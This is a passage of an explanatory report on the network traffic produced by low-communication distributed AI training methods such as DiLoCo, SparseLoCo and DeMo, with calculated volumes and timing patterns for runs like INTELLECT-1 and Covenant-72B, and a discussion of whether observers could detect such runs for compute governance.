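# Network traffic from low-communication AI training, and whether outside observers could recognise it

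## What does training across distant sites send over the network?

Low-communication training is a family of methods for training one AI model on groups of chips that are far apart and have only a modest connection between them. Each group, or site, exchanges data with the others rarely, in compressed form, or both. The data crosses a wide-area network, which joins distant places, rather than the cabling inside one data centre. One reason to train this way is to draw electricity from many places at once. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, sketches a run that draws 10 gigawatts from a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Smaller groups want to pool machines that none of them could afford to gather in one building.

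The methods also weaken an assumption behind many proposed AI rules, that a government can find out who is training a powerful model by looking for the data centre, as it can for now. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) notes that proposals to govern AI through its hardware often assume large, detectable clusters of chips, and that developers could arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes one such proposal from the institute, an agreement between states to require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip). The obvious gap is that a developer could connect many clusters just under that limit over a network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*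 (2026) warns that even the largest runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Two researchers in the field, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, think such fears are overstated. They told Transformer, for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, even counting chips spread over several locations, so a government could watch those companies. Their argument holds for the largest models but is weaker for smaller ones. If training runs can no longer be found by looking for data centres, the traffic between sites is one of the few outward signs left, so it matters whether an internet provider, a backbone operator or an intelligence agency could recognise it.

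### Ordinary training and its constant exchange

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the search for good values. In each step, the training software runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, and computes a gradient. The gradient has one number per parameter, which gives how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Software called an optimizer then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. A long run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

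A single chip would take too long to finish a large training run, so developers divide the work among many. In data-parallel training, they keep several complete copies of the model and give each one a different slice of every batch of training data. Each copy computes a gradient from its slice, and the copies then average their gradients. Every copy applies that average, so they are all identical again before the next step.

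The copies must exchange data at every step, and each contributes one number for every parameter in the model. In large clusters this happens every few hundred milliseconds. A slow link delays every copy because, as Mark Russinovich explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the other chips sit idle until the last one has finished. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model of 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek v3, and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. One uncompressed exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs about 235,000 of them, so the exchanges would take roughly 5,000 years.

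### DiLoCo, step by step

The best-known way around this is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind (*DiLoCo*, 2023). It lets the copies diverge for a while and then reconciles them. One round goes as follows, where $t$ is the round number and $M$ is the number of sites.

1. Every site copies the shared model, $\theta^{(t-1)}$.
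2. Site $m$ trains its copy on its own portion of the data for $H$ inner steps. These are ordinary training steps with an ordinary optimizer (AdamW, the usual choice for language models), and they need no contact with other sites. The site ends up with its own version of the model, $\theta_m^{(t)}$.
3. The site subtracts its new version from the copy it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient.
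4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, treats this average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model. Every site takes over the result, and the next round begins.

Steps 4 and 5 are the two update equations:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_m^{(t)}\right)$$

$$\theta^{(t)} = \text{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}, \Delta^{(t)}\right)$$

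Suppose one parameter stands at 1.00 in the shared model. After $H$ inner steps, one site has moved it to 0.90 and another to 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts that average from 1.00 and gets 0.92, which is the average of the two sites' values. Douillard and colleagues found that Nesterov momentum worked better. It carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in the same direction moves faster.

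*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "pseudo-gradient" for what the DeepMind papers call the "outer gradient". "Pseudo" is accurate because the averaged difference is generally not the gradient of any function, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) points out. Although that paper also notes that the theory behind the outer step is incomplete, the step is used because it works in practice.

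How well it works depends on $H$. Douillard and colleagues tried values from 50 to 2,000 on a model of 150 million parameters and chose 500 as the default. Communicating more often gave a better model, but going below 500 helped little. Even at 1,000, the perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better) was only 2.9% higher than at 50. In their main experiment, eight sites trained for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps, starting from a model that had already completed 24,000 steps of ordinary training. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training that used the same computing power and data but communicated 500 times as often. In practice, a site sends data every few minutes instead of several times a second.

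Those models had at most 400 million parameters, so the result might not have held for larger ones. Charles and colleagues tested models from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, with $H$ set to 30. With eight sites, the smallest model's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was 3.9% worse than under data-parallel training. At 2.4 billion parameters, the gap was 1.1% with eight sites and had vanished with two. Splitting a run across many sites therefore makes the loss worse, but less so as models grow, which removes one reason to doubt that anyone would train large models this way.

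Later runs have mostly used a much smaller $H$ than the original 500. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained with contributors on several continents, used 100 inner steps, according to Epoch AI. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, used 30. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) set $H$ to 24 in a version that sends the model in pieces and does not make the sites wait for each other. A smaller $H$ does not necessarily make the links busier, because each step takes longer when the model is large and the site is small. INTELLECT-1's 100 inner steps took about 38 minutes.

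### What leaves a site and what stays

In the synchronization at the end of each round, each site sends pseudo-gradients and receives the combined update in some form. The gradients of the inner steps stay within the site, as does the heavy traffic between chips that they cause. In Covenant-72B, for example, each participant split the model across at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which exchanged data at full speed over local connections. The inner optimizer also keeps running totals for every parameter, and in DiLoCo each site retains its own totals from one round to the next.

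Besides pseudo-gradients, the network carries training text, full copies of the model and small coordination messages. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues put the training text in online storage, already converted into the numerical form the model reads, and participants downloaded portions in the background before they needed them. A site that joins late or returns after a failure needs a full copy of the current model. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site reports its progress to a central program after every inner step, so there is some traffic even when no part of the model is being sent.

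An alternative to DiLoCo and its descendants is to split the model itself, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. The startup Pluralis does this, according to Epoch AI. The approach suits machines too small to hold a whole model, but they communicate during every step, without long silences between synchronizations. Most of the published evidence on training over long distances concerns the DiLoCo family, though, and claims about what "distributed training traffic" looks like are usually about that family.

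### One owner or many

Two quite different kinds of training use these techniques, and policy discussions often conflate them. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose calling it distributed training when one organisation coordinates a run across several distant pools of chips, and decentralised training when a community contributes the machines and no central body coordinates them. Others use the terms more loosely, and Epoch AI writes "decentralized" for both.

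Large companies connect distant data centres with dedicated optical fibre. Microsoft has linked its new AI data centre in Atlanta to a sister site in Wisconsin this way, as part of a network for which it has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre. Smaller firms now sell similar connections. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart over 12 strands of dark fibre (cable already in the ground but not in use) and presents them to customers as one cluster. Owners of such links can exchange data often and may not need low-communication methods at all. If they do use those methods, the links can have far less capacity. Google DeepMind trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes as achievable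 with the existing internet connections between data centres.

Decentralised runs depend on low-communication methods, or on the Pluralis approach, because their participants are connected only by the public internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B. Pluralis used less powerful hardware. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters. It is debatable how decentralised these projects are. INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved contributors. In Covenant-72B, a validator program chose which contributions counted in each round, and participants exchanged them through storage run by a single company, Cloudflare. Kryś and colleagues observed in 2025 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised.

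Regulators worry most about a third case, in which one organisation controls the whole run, as in distributed training, but rents or owns modest sites and connects them over ordinary networks without telling anyone. This is harder to notice than the other two cases, because the organisers of an open run advertise for participants, and a technology giant that lays fibre between gigawatt campuses is hard to overlook. Kryś and colleagues discuss a version of the third case called "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. They are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it, but they argue that low-communication methods make it significantly more feasible than before.

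### What encryption hides

Anyone running such an operation would encrypt the traffic, as most organisations now do with everything they send between sites. Encryption scrambles the content of each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, so that only someone with the key can read it. An observer without the key, such as a network provider along the route, cannot tell from a packet's content whether it carries pseudo-gradients, model parameters or part of a film.

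Ordinary internet encryption leaves the sending and receiving addresses exposed, because the network must be able to read an address to deliver each packet. It also does little to disguise how much data passes, since the encrypted version is about as long as the original, and it does not change when the data passes or in which direction. An observer can therefore use addresses, sizes, times and direction, though often only from flow records, which briefly summarise each connection.

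Whether that is enough is disputed. Kryś and colleagues suggest that monitoring how much data a pool of chips exchanges, and with which addresses, might expose a divided run, but they expect this to be difficult unless cloud providers share information with each other. They also think a developer could probably make the pattern less recognisable. Their paper does not test either point.

Of the four visible properties, size depends most directly on the model. A pseudo-gradient contains one number for every parameter, so doubling the parameters doubles the data sent at each synchronization if nothing else changes. Compression makes it harder to infer the model's size from the byte count. An observer who knew the compression scheme could still estimate the model's size, but without that knowledge could only narrow it to a wide range.

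## How much data does it send?

A rough estimate of the payload needs only the number of parameters $N$, the number of bits $b$ that it takes to write out one parameter's change in full, and the compression ratio $c$. In bytes, the payload is

$$P = \frac{N \times b}{8 \times c}$$

where the 8 converts bits to bytes. At the usual 32 bits and without compression, a model of 10 billion parameters has a payload of 40 gigabytes (GB). Network operators quote speeds in bits, and 40 GB is 320 gigabits, which a link of 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s) carries in a little over five minutes.

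A site may send or receive more than one payload per round, so its average traffic is

$$\text{mean rate} = \frac{\text{bytes per round}}{\text{round length}}$$

The round length is the time for $H$ inner steps plus any pause for the exchange. The mean rate determines total monthly traffic. The burst rate, which is the rate during the exchange, is higher than the mean if the site sends nothing for the rest of the round.

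### How many payloads cross a site's link

Sites usually average their numbers by passing them around a ring. Each of the $n$ sites cuts its payload into $n$ pieces, and at each hop it sends one piece to its neighbour. On the first trip around the ring, each site adds its own values to the piece it receives, until every site holds one piece of the finished sum. On the second trip, the sites pass the finished pieces along until every site has all of them. Each trip takes $n-1$ hops, and each hop carries $1/n$ of a payload, so every site sends $2(n-1)/n$ payloads and receives the same amount. That is one payload each way for two sites and nearly two for a large number of sites.

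*DiLoCoX* (2025) applies this formula to a model of 100 billion parameters on three clusters. At 32 bits per parameter, each cluster must move 533.3 GB per round, which takes 1.18 hours at 1 Gb/s, while 500 one-second inner steps take only about eight minutes. The paper concludes that models of this size need more than tenfold compression. Charles and colleagues use the same expression as a lower bound on the time for an exchange, so a better route between the sites would not help much, and only a smaller payload or a larger $H$ would.

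In the other common arrangement, every site fetches every other site's update and does the averaging itself. If the sites upload to shared storage, as in Covenant-72B, each one sends a single payload and receives $n-1$. With 14 sites, each sends 1 payload and receives 13, compared with 1.86 in each direction for a ring. This arrangement suits updates that contain only a few of the parameters, because different sites pick different parameters and a running sum would grow as it travelled around a ring.

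Published payloads often leave out this multiplication. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), for example, counts one upload per site per round, although each site also downloads the combined update, and it warns that its figures are not measurements of network traffic. Real traffic also includes packet headers and repeated transmissions. Even the parameter count can mislead. Templar's *Introducing PULSELoCo* puts the uncompressed gradient of a "7B" model at about 30.5 GB, which at four bytes each implies 7.6 billion parameters. (Templar is the training platform of Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B.)

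### Fewer bits per number

Quantization replaces each 32-bit number with a short code for one of a few preset levels. INTELLECT-1 used eight bits, which allow 256 levels. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes INTELLECT-1's scheme and adopts it for the paper's own method, SparseLoCo. The software divides the range from six standard deviations below the mean to six above into equal bins. It sends each value's bin number, and the receiver looks up the average value for that bin.

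The method needs fewer than eight bits per value. When Sarfi and colleagues trained a model of 512 million parameters with SparseLoCo, the final loss was 2.70 with 2, 3, 4 or 32 bits, but 4.79 with one bit. Going from 32 bits to 2 makes the payload 16 times smaller, so any larger saving has to come from leaving some values out.

### Sending only the largest changes

Top-k sparsification sends only the $k$ largest values in each group and leaves out the rest. In Covenant-72B, the software divided the pseudo-gradient into groups of 4,096 values and kept the 64 largest in each, one value in 64. The receiver also has to know where each value belongs. A position among 4,096 takes 12 bits, since $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, and the quantized value takes only 2. The positions therefore make up six-sevenths of the payload. For a whole group, the calculation is

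$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times (12 + 2)} = \frac{131{,}072}{896} \approx 146$$

which agrees with the compression of "more than 146×" that Lidin and colleagues report. It also shows that they count from 32-bit numbers. Measured against 16-bit numbers, the same payload would be only 73 times smaller, so a compression ratio means little without its starting point.

Better coding of the positions would reduce the data slightly. Lidin and colleagues calculate a theoretical minimum of 7.36 bits per kept value, but they stayed with 12 bits because getting close to the minimum took too much processing. Sarfi and colleagues designed a code that comes within 0.6 bits of the theoretical minimum at the settings they tried.

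When only some values are sent, estimates that leave out their positions are too low. Epoch AI suggests that INTELLECT-1's methods could train a model eight times larger over the same links if they used 4-bit values and sent only a quarter of them. But each value sent would also need at least 3.2 bits for its position, so the payload would shrink by a calculated factor of about 4.4, not 8.

Simply discarding 63 values in 64 would lose most of what a site has learned in the round. Error feedback prevents this by storing whatever the site did not send and adding it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. In SparseLoCo, site $m$ starts from its pseudo-gradient, $\Delta_m^{(t)}$, and calculates

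$$\hat{\Delta}_m^{(t)} = Q\left(\text{Top-}k\left(\beta e_m^{(t-1)} + \Delta_m^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

$$e_m^{(t)} = \beta e_m^{(t-1)} + \Delta_m^{(t)} - \hat{\Delta}_m^{(t)}$$

In the first line, the site adds the stored remainder $e_m$, faded slightly by the factor $\beta$ (0.95 in Covenant-72B), then picks the largest values and quantizes them with $Q$. The result, $\hat{\Delta}_m$, is all that it sends. The second line stores the new remainder. Every site then averages the $M$ updates and takes a step of size $\alpha$:

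$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \alpha \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat{\Delta}_m^{(t)}$$

Suppose one parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.02 in every round and the site sends only values above 0.05. It sends nothing for that parameter in the first round. In the second, the accumulated total is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.039, which is still too small. In the third, the total reaches 0.057 and the site sends it. Small changes that keep the same sign are therefore sent late, and those that alternate in sign mostly cancel out.

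That is close to what the outer optimizer's momentum does in DiLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues found that error feedback can replace this momentum, and that keeping both made the model much worse. Their comparison, on the 512-million-parameter model with eight sites, gives an idea of the savings. The percentages are the share of values that a site sends.

| Method | Payload | Synchronizations | Total payload per site (calculated) | Final loss |
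|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, 16-bit | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit, $H$ = 15 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12%, $H$ = 15 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78%, $H$ = 15 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo at 3.12% beat DiLoCo with a payload 30 times smaller, and it came within 0.01 of data-parallel training while sending almost 900 times less data in total. The models in the study were small, with at most 2 billion parameters. At that size, SparseLoCo was still slightly ahead of DiLoCo (2.36 against 2.37).

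The savings from compression and from a very large $H$ can't simply be multiplied together, because after more inner steps the important changes are spread over more parameters. With eight sites, the density that gave the best model was about 3% at $H$ = 15 and 25% at $H$ = 100. Per inner step, that is 0.21% and 0.25% of the values (a calculation), so a developer who wants the best model at each setting sends about the same total amount, but in fewer and larger exchanges when $H$ is larger. To send less, the developer has to accept a worse model. At $H$ = 100, reducing the density from 25% to 3.12% raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.96.

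### DeMo, which compresses but does not wait

Unlike DiLoCo, DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization) has sites exchange data at every step but send very little each time. In *DeMo*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that each site keeps its own momentum (here a running total of recent gradients), which can differ from the momentum at other sites. The software transforms the momentum into a set of frequencies, much as JPEG compression does with an image, and sends only the largest components. It subtracts these from the momentum and keeps the remainder there for later steps, so the momentum also serves as the store for error feedback.

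Peng and colleagues report that DeMo sends up to 85 times less data per chip than ordinary data-parallel training, on models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters. Templar's *CCLoco* reports a reduction of up to 500 times, but that includes quantization and is relative to unquantized training. Templar used DeMo for an early 1-billion-parameter run and found that the exchanges often took as long as the computing, because they came after every step. Lidin and colleagues list DeMo as the optimizer for Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. At the lower of the two densities that Sarfi and colleagues tested, a model of that size would send about 0.8 GB at every step, by this report's calculation.

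### INTELLECT-1

The volumes for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B below are calculated from published settings rather than measured on a network link. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and sent 8 bits for each, so its payload was 10 GB. At its peak, about 14 sites took part. In a ring, each would send 18.6 GB per round and receive as much. Each would send 10 GB if there were only two sites, and no more than 20 GB however many there were, so an observer could learn little about the number of sites from the volume on one link.

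Lidin and colleagues, who compare the run with their own, report that the sites computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 8.3 minutes. Transferring 18.6 GB in 8.3 minutes requires a burst rate of about 300 megabits per second (Mb/s) in each direction, and the mean over the full 46.3-minute round is 54 Mb/s. Epoch AI puts the exchange at 7 minutes, which would raise the burst rate to about 350 Mb/s but the mean only to 55 Mb/s. The mean is more reliable because an error in the exchange time changes the round length only slightly. The true burst rate may be higher than both estimates, since the synchronization time can include work other than sending data.

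### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B had seven times as many parameters but a payload only a fifth as large. Keeping one value in 64 leaves 1.125 billion values, which come to 1.97 GB at 14 bits each. Without compression, the payload would have been 288 GB.

The download is far larger. The organisers capped each round at 20 contributions, so a contributor would fetch up to 19 payloads from the others, or 37.4 GB. At the run's average of 16.9 contributors, it would fetch 31.3 GB. A ring with 8-bit values, as in INTELLECT-1, would have moved 137 GB each way for a model of this size. Compared with that, Covenant-72B's method cuts the upload about 70-fold but the download less than 4-fold. With more than about 73 contributors, the download would be larger than the ring's.

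| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Bits sent per parameter | 8 | 0.22 (calculated) |
| Inner steps per round | 100 | 30 |
| Computing, then exchange | 38 min, 8.3 min | 20 min, 70 s |
| Sent per round (calculated) | 18.6 GB | 1.97 GB |
| Received per round (calculated) | 18.6 GB | up to 37.4 GB |
| Mean rate sent (calculated) | 54 Mb/s | 12 Mb/s |
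| Mean rate received (calculated) | 54 Mb/s | up to 236 Mb/s |
| Sent in 30 days (calculated) | 17 TB | 4 TB |
| Received in 30 days (calculated) | 17 TB | up to 76 TB |

Training Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) took about 5,500 rounds. A site that took part from beginning to end would have uploaded about 11 terabytes (TB) and downloaded about 170 TB. Most households use far less than 1 TB (1,000 GB) in a month.

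The training text adds little to this traffic. Each site processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per inner step, or 11.8 million tokens per round. At four bytes per token, that is 47 MB, roughly a thousandth of the download. A new copy of the model is 144 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so a site that joins late downloads as much at the start as in about four ordinary rounds. Some sites also produced traffic without contributing to the model. On average, 24.4 sites submitted updates at each step, but the validator program selected only 16.9.

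### Link speeds that do not fit

Lidin and colleagues give 70 seconds for the exchange, assuming no site exceeds 110 Mb/s up or 500 Mb/s down. The calculated volumes are too large to transfer in that time at those speeds. Uploading 1.97 GB at 110 Mb/s takes 143 seconds, twice the time available, and downloading 37.4 GB at 500 Mb/s takes ten minutes. To finish within 70 seconds, a site would need at least 225 Mb/s up and 4.3 Gb/s down. The real requirement is higher, because their 70 seconds also includes compression and updating the model.

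The volume is hard to dispute because it follows from the compression settings, which reproduce the stated ratio of 146. Better coding of the positions could not close the gap, since the upload would take 96 seconds even at the theoretical minimum. The 70 seconds also has some support from Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, which puts the communication overhead at 6%. In a round of 21 minutes and 10 seconds, 70 seconds is 5.5%. The link speeds are therefore the most doubtful of the three figures.

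The SparseLoCo paper suggests that the numbers came from a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, which Sarfi and colleagues describe in an appendix. They measured the 70 seconds at a single test site, and the peak speeds they observed were 500 and 110 Mb/s. The figures may therefore not describe a typical participant, but this does not explain how even one site could exchange that much data so quickly. The same problem appears in a smaller run cited by Lidin and colleagues, with an 8-billion-parameter model, 15 sites, the same link speeds and an exchange time of 12 seconds. If it used the same compression, the upload alone would take 16 seconds and the download 49.

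One possible explanation is a confusion of units. If the speeds were in megabytes per second rather than megabits, they would be eight times faster. At the average number of contributors, the larger model's upload would then take 18 seconds and its download 63 seconds, for a total near 70 seconds if the two overlap. The smaller model would need about 8 of its 12 seconds. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and neither paper confirms it. But a site with eight B200 chips is probably in a data centre, where a connection of several gigabits per second would not be unusual.

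Which figure is right affects the pattern of traffic an observer would see more than its volume. If the exchange took 70 seconds, the download would be a short burst at more than 4 Gb/s. If the stated speeds were right, the download would run at 500 Mb/s for ten minutes, the round would last about 32 minutes instead of 21, and the monthly download would fall from 76 TB to about 50 TB.

### What changes the monthly total

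Since the payload is proportional to the number of parameters, a larger model might seem certain to produce more traffic per month. With the same chips at each site, it does not. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the rule behind Epoch AI's estimate of $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations for INTELLECT-1. If a site performs $F$ operations per second and processes $B$ tokens per inner step, its computing time per round is $6NHB/F$. With $q$ bits sent per parameter, the payload is $Nq$ bits. Dividing the second by the first gives the mean rate for one payload per round:

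$$\text{mean rate} \approx \frac{Nq}{6NHB/F} = \frac{qF}{6HB}$$

The parameter count cancels out because a model twice as large sends twice as much per round, but each round takes twice as long. Doubling the site's computing power doubles the mean rate, and doubling $H$ halves it if the compression stays the same. The formula leaves out the exchange time, so it slightly overestimates the rate if the site stops computing during the exchange. For Covenant-72B it gives 13 Mb/s, compared with 12 Mb/s in the table.

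When participants in Covenant-72B sped up their software or used better hardware, Covenant AI shortened the time allowed for computing, so exchanges happened more often. Raising $H$ to the 500 inner steps of the original DiLoCo would have reduced Covenant-72B's traffic to about 0.25 TB up and 5 TB down per month, although the SparseLoCo experiments suggest that the model would have been worse at the same density.

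The cancellation does not hold for mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many large models are of this type. Their computing time depends on the parameters in use, but the sites still have to synchronize all of them. Sarfi and colleagues tested SparseLoCo on a small mixture of experts with 645 million parameters, of which 273 million are active at a time. For a given amount of computing, such a model sends 2.4 times as much data as an ordinary one, which is the ratio of its total to active parameters. In some of the largest open models, that ratio is well above ten.

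In a trillion-parameter version of Covenant-72B with the same compression and 20 contributors, each site would send 27 GB and receive 520 GB per round. These amounts don't depend on the site's chips, but the length of the round does. The table gives three possibilities, all calculated, and assumes that the exchange takes the same share of the round as in Covenant-72B.

| Computing power per site | Chips per site | Round length | Sent in 30 days | Received in 30 days |
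|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 B200s | 4.9 hours | 4 TB | 76 TB |
| Grows in line with the model | about 110 B200s | 21 minutes | 56 TB | 1,100 TB |
| Grows with the square of the model's size | about 1,500 B200s | 3.4 minutes | 350 TB | 6,700 TB |

The first row is impractical, since training on even as little text as Covenant-72B used would take more than three years. The last row follows Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a developer with a larger model also trains it on proportionally more text and builds a cluster to match. Computing time per round then shrinks as the payload grows, even allowing for larger batches. The mean download rate would be around 21 Gb/s per site, so a developer at that scale would have good reason to use a larger $H$ or a more efficient way of combining the updates. Sending the model in pieces, as Decoupled DiLoCo does, would lower peak traffic but not the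 total.

The bytes in one round therefore reflect the size of the model, while the monthly total depends more on the computing power at the site. A site that downloads 76 TB a month could be training either the 72-billion-parameter model or the trillion-parameter one on the same eight chips. An observer could tell them apart only by the pattern of downloads, which would be 37 GB every 21 minutes for the smaller model and 520 GB every five hours for the larger one.

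## When is the data sent, and does it form a regular pattern?

In the original DiLoCo, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every site stops training while the sites exchange data, which engineers call a blocking exchange. An observer watching one site's link would see very little traffic during the inner steps and a burst at each exchange. A burst that returns at regular intervals is the easiest feature of this traffic to search for. Newer designs remove the burst by spreading the same data over the whole round.

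### Blocking rounds

The duty cycle is the share of a round during which synchronization traffic flows:

$$\text{duty cycle} = \frac{T_{\text{exchange}}}{T_{\text{compute}} + T_{\text{exchange}}}$$

INTELLECT-1 computed for 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 8.3 minutes, so the exchange took up 18% of the time. Covenant-72B computed for 20 minutes and spent 70 seconds on the exchange, or 5.5% of the time. Covenant-72B's true figure may be lower, because not all of the 70 seconds was spent sending data. It would be about 38% if the slow link speeds that Lidin and colleagues give were right and the 70 seconds wrong.

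The same training method can have very different duty cycles on different links. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, compare three sets of sites that all computed for 38 minutes per round. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the sites were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when some were in Asia as well. The duty cycles are 4%, 14% and 17%. (Elsewhere the same report puts communication at 2–10% of training time, which its own table contradicts for any group of sites that spanned an ocean.)

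Some traffic continues between bursts. Each INTELLECT-1 site sent a short "heartbeat" message every two seconds to show that it was still running, and a background program measured the speed of the links between sites. The heartbeats were tiny compared with a burst, as were Covenant-72B's background downloads of training text, but the speed tests may not have been.

How regular the bursts are depends on what sets the length of a round. Covenant-72B had a fixed computing window of 20 minutes, so its rounds were nearly equal in length when the exchange went smoothly. INTELLECT-1's rounds varied more. Some of its global exchanges took up to twice the median time, which would stretch a round from 46 minutes to about 54. Each round began when the previous one ended, so one slow exchange delayed every later burst.

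Longer interruptions also broke the regular pattern. Every few days a new site joined INTELLECT-1, and the others usually paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the model from one of them. The run took 42 days, although its roughly 930 rounds (calculated from the number of steps) would fit into 30 days. Pauses, failures and restarts presumably took up the other 12 days.

### How to find a rhythm

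To test for a rhythm, an observer counts the bytes on a link in equal intervals, such as one minute, which gives a series of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$. Autocorrelation compares this series with a copy of itself shifted by $k$ intervals:

$$r(k) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-k} (x_t - \bar{x})(x_{t+k} - \bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} (x_t - \bar{x})^2}$$

If high counts tend to follow other high counts $k$ intervals later, $r(k)$ is well above zero, but it is near zero if counts $k$ intervals apart are uncorrelated. Bursts that return every 21 minutes produce peaks in $r(k)$ at shifts of 21, 42 and 63 minutes.

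A frequency spectrum shows the same information by breaking the series into waves and giving the strength of each. Covenant-72B's rounds of 21 minutes and 10 seconds repeat 68 times a day, so the spectrum has a peak at 68 cycles per day. It also has peaks at 136, 204 and further multiples because the traffic comes in short bursts, not a smooth wave. A single day of counts would contain 68 repetitions of Covenant-72B's pattern and 31 of INTELLECT-1's, enough to make either obvious on an otherwise quiet link.

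Variation in round length makes later bursts harder to predict. If round lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, an observer could predict the next burst to within about 2 minutes. The uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so it would be 10 minutes for the 25th burst. The autocorrelation would still have a clear first peak, followed by lower and wider ones.

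### How the counting interval changes the picture

The table gives the readings at three counting intervals for a full Covenant-72B download (37.4 GB in 70 seconds) on a link with no other traffic. All the figures are calculated.

| Counting interval | Readings that contain the burst | Empty readings between bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 32.1 GB, then 5.3 GB (4.3 and 0.7 Gb/s), if the burst starts with the minute | 19 |
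| 5 minutes | 37.4 GB (1.0 Gb/s), if it falls within one interval | 3 |
| 1 hour | 75 or 112 GB (166 or 249 Mb/s) | none |

One-minute counts preserve the burst's height and most of its shape. Five-minute counts still show the regular timing, but the burst appears at less than a quarter of its actual height because 70 seconds of traffic are averaged with almost four minutes of no traffic. In nearly a quarter of rounds, the burst would also be split between two intervals and appear even lower.

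The timing is less exact too. A round lasts 4.23 five-minute intervals, so the bursts appear four intervals apart in most rounds and five apart in some. The autocorrelation therefore has a peak at 20 minutes and a weaker one at 25. It is much higher at 85 minutes, which is almost exactly four rounds.

Hourly counts hide the real rhythm. Most hours contain three bursts and about one in six contains two, so an observer would see a false rhythm that repeats about every six hours. The counting interval generally has to be shorter than half the round, which means under about ten minutes for Covenant-72B and under about 23 minutes for INTELLECT-1.

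Whether the burst stands out also depends on what other traffic the link carries. An extra 1 Gb/s for five minutes would stand out on a small company's connection, but could be lost in the normal fluctuations of a link that many data-centre customers share.

### Streaming DiLoCo

Blocking leaves the chips idle during the exchange, so the duty cycle equals the share of computing time that the developer loses. Blocking also requires a link fast enough for the burst, although the link carries little data for the rest of the round. If Covenant-72B's downloads were spread evenly over the round, a link 18 times slower would be enough.

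At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, addressed both problems with three changes to DiLoCo.

1. The sites divide the model into fragments and synchronize one fragment at a time. With $H$ = 100 and two fragments, for example, they exchange one fragment after steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other after steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still gets 100 inner steps between exchanges.
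2. The sites continue training while a fragment is in transit. They allow it a fixed number of inner steps, $\tau$, to arrive, and then merge it into their copies of the model.
3. The sites send each value in 4 bits.

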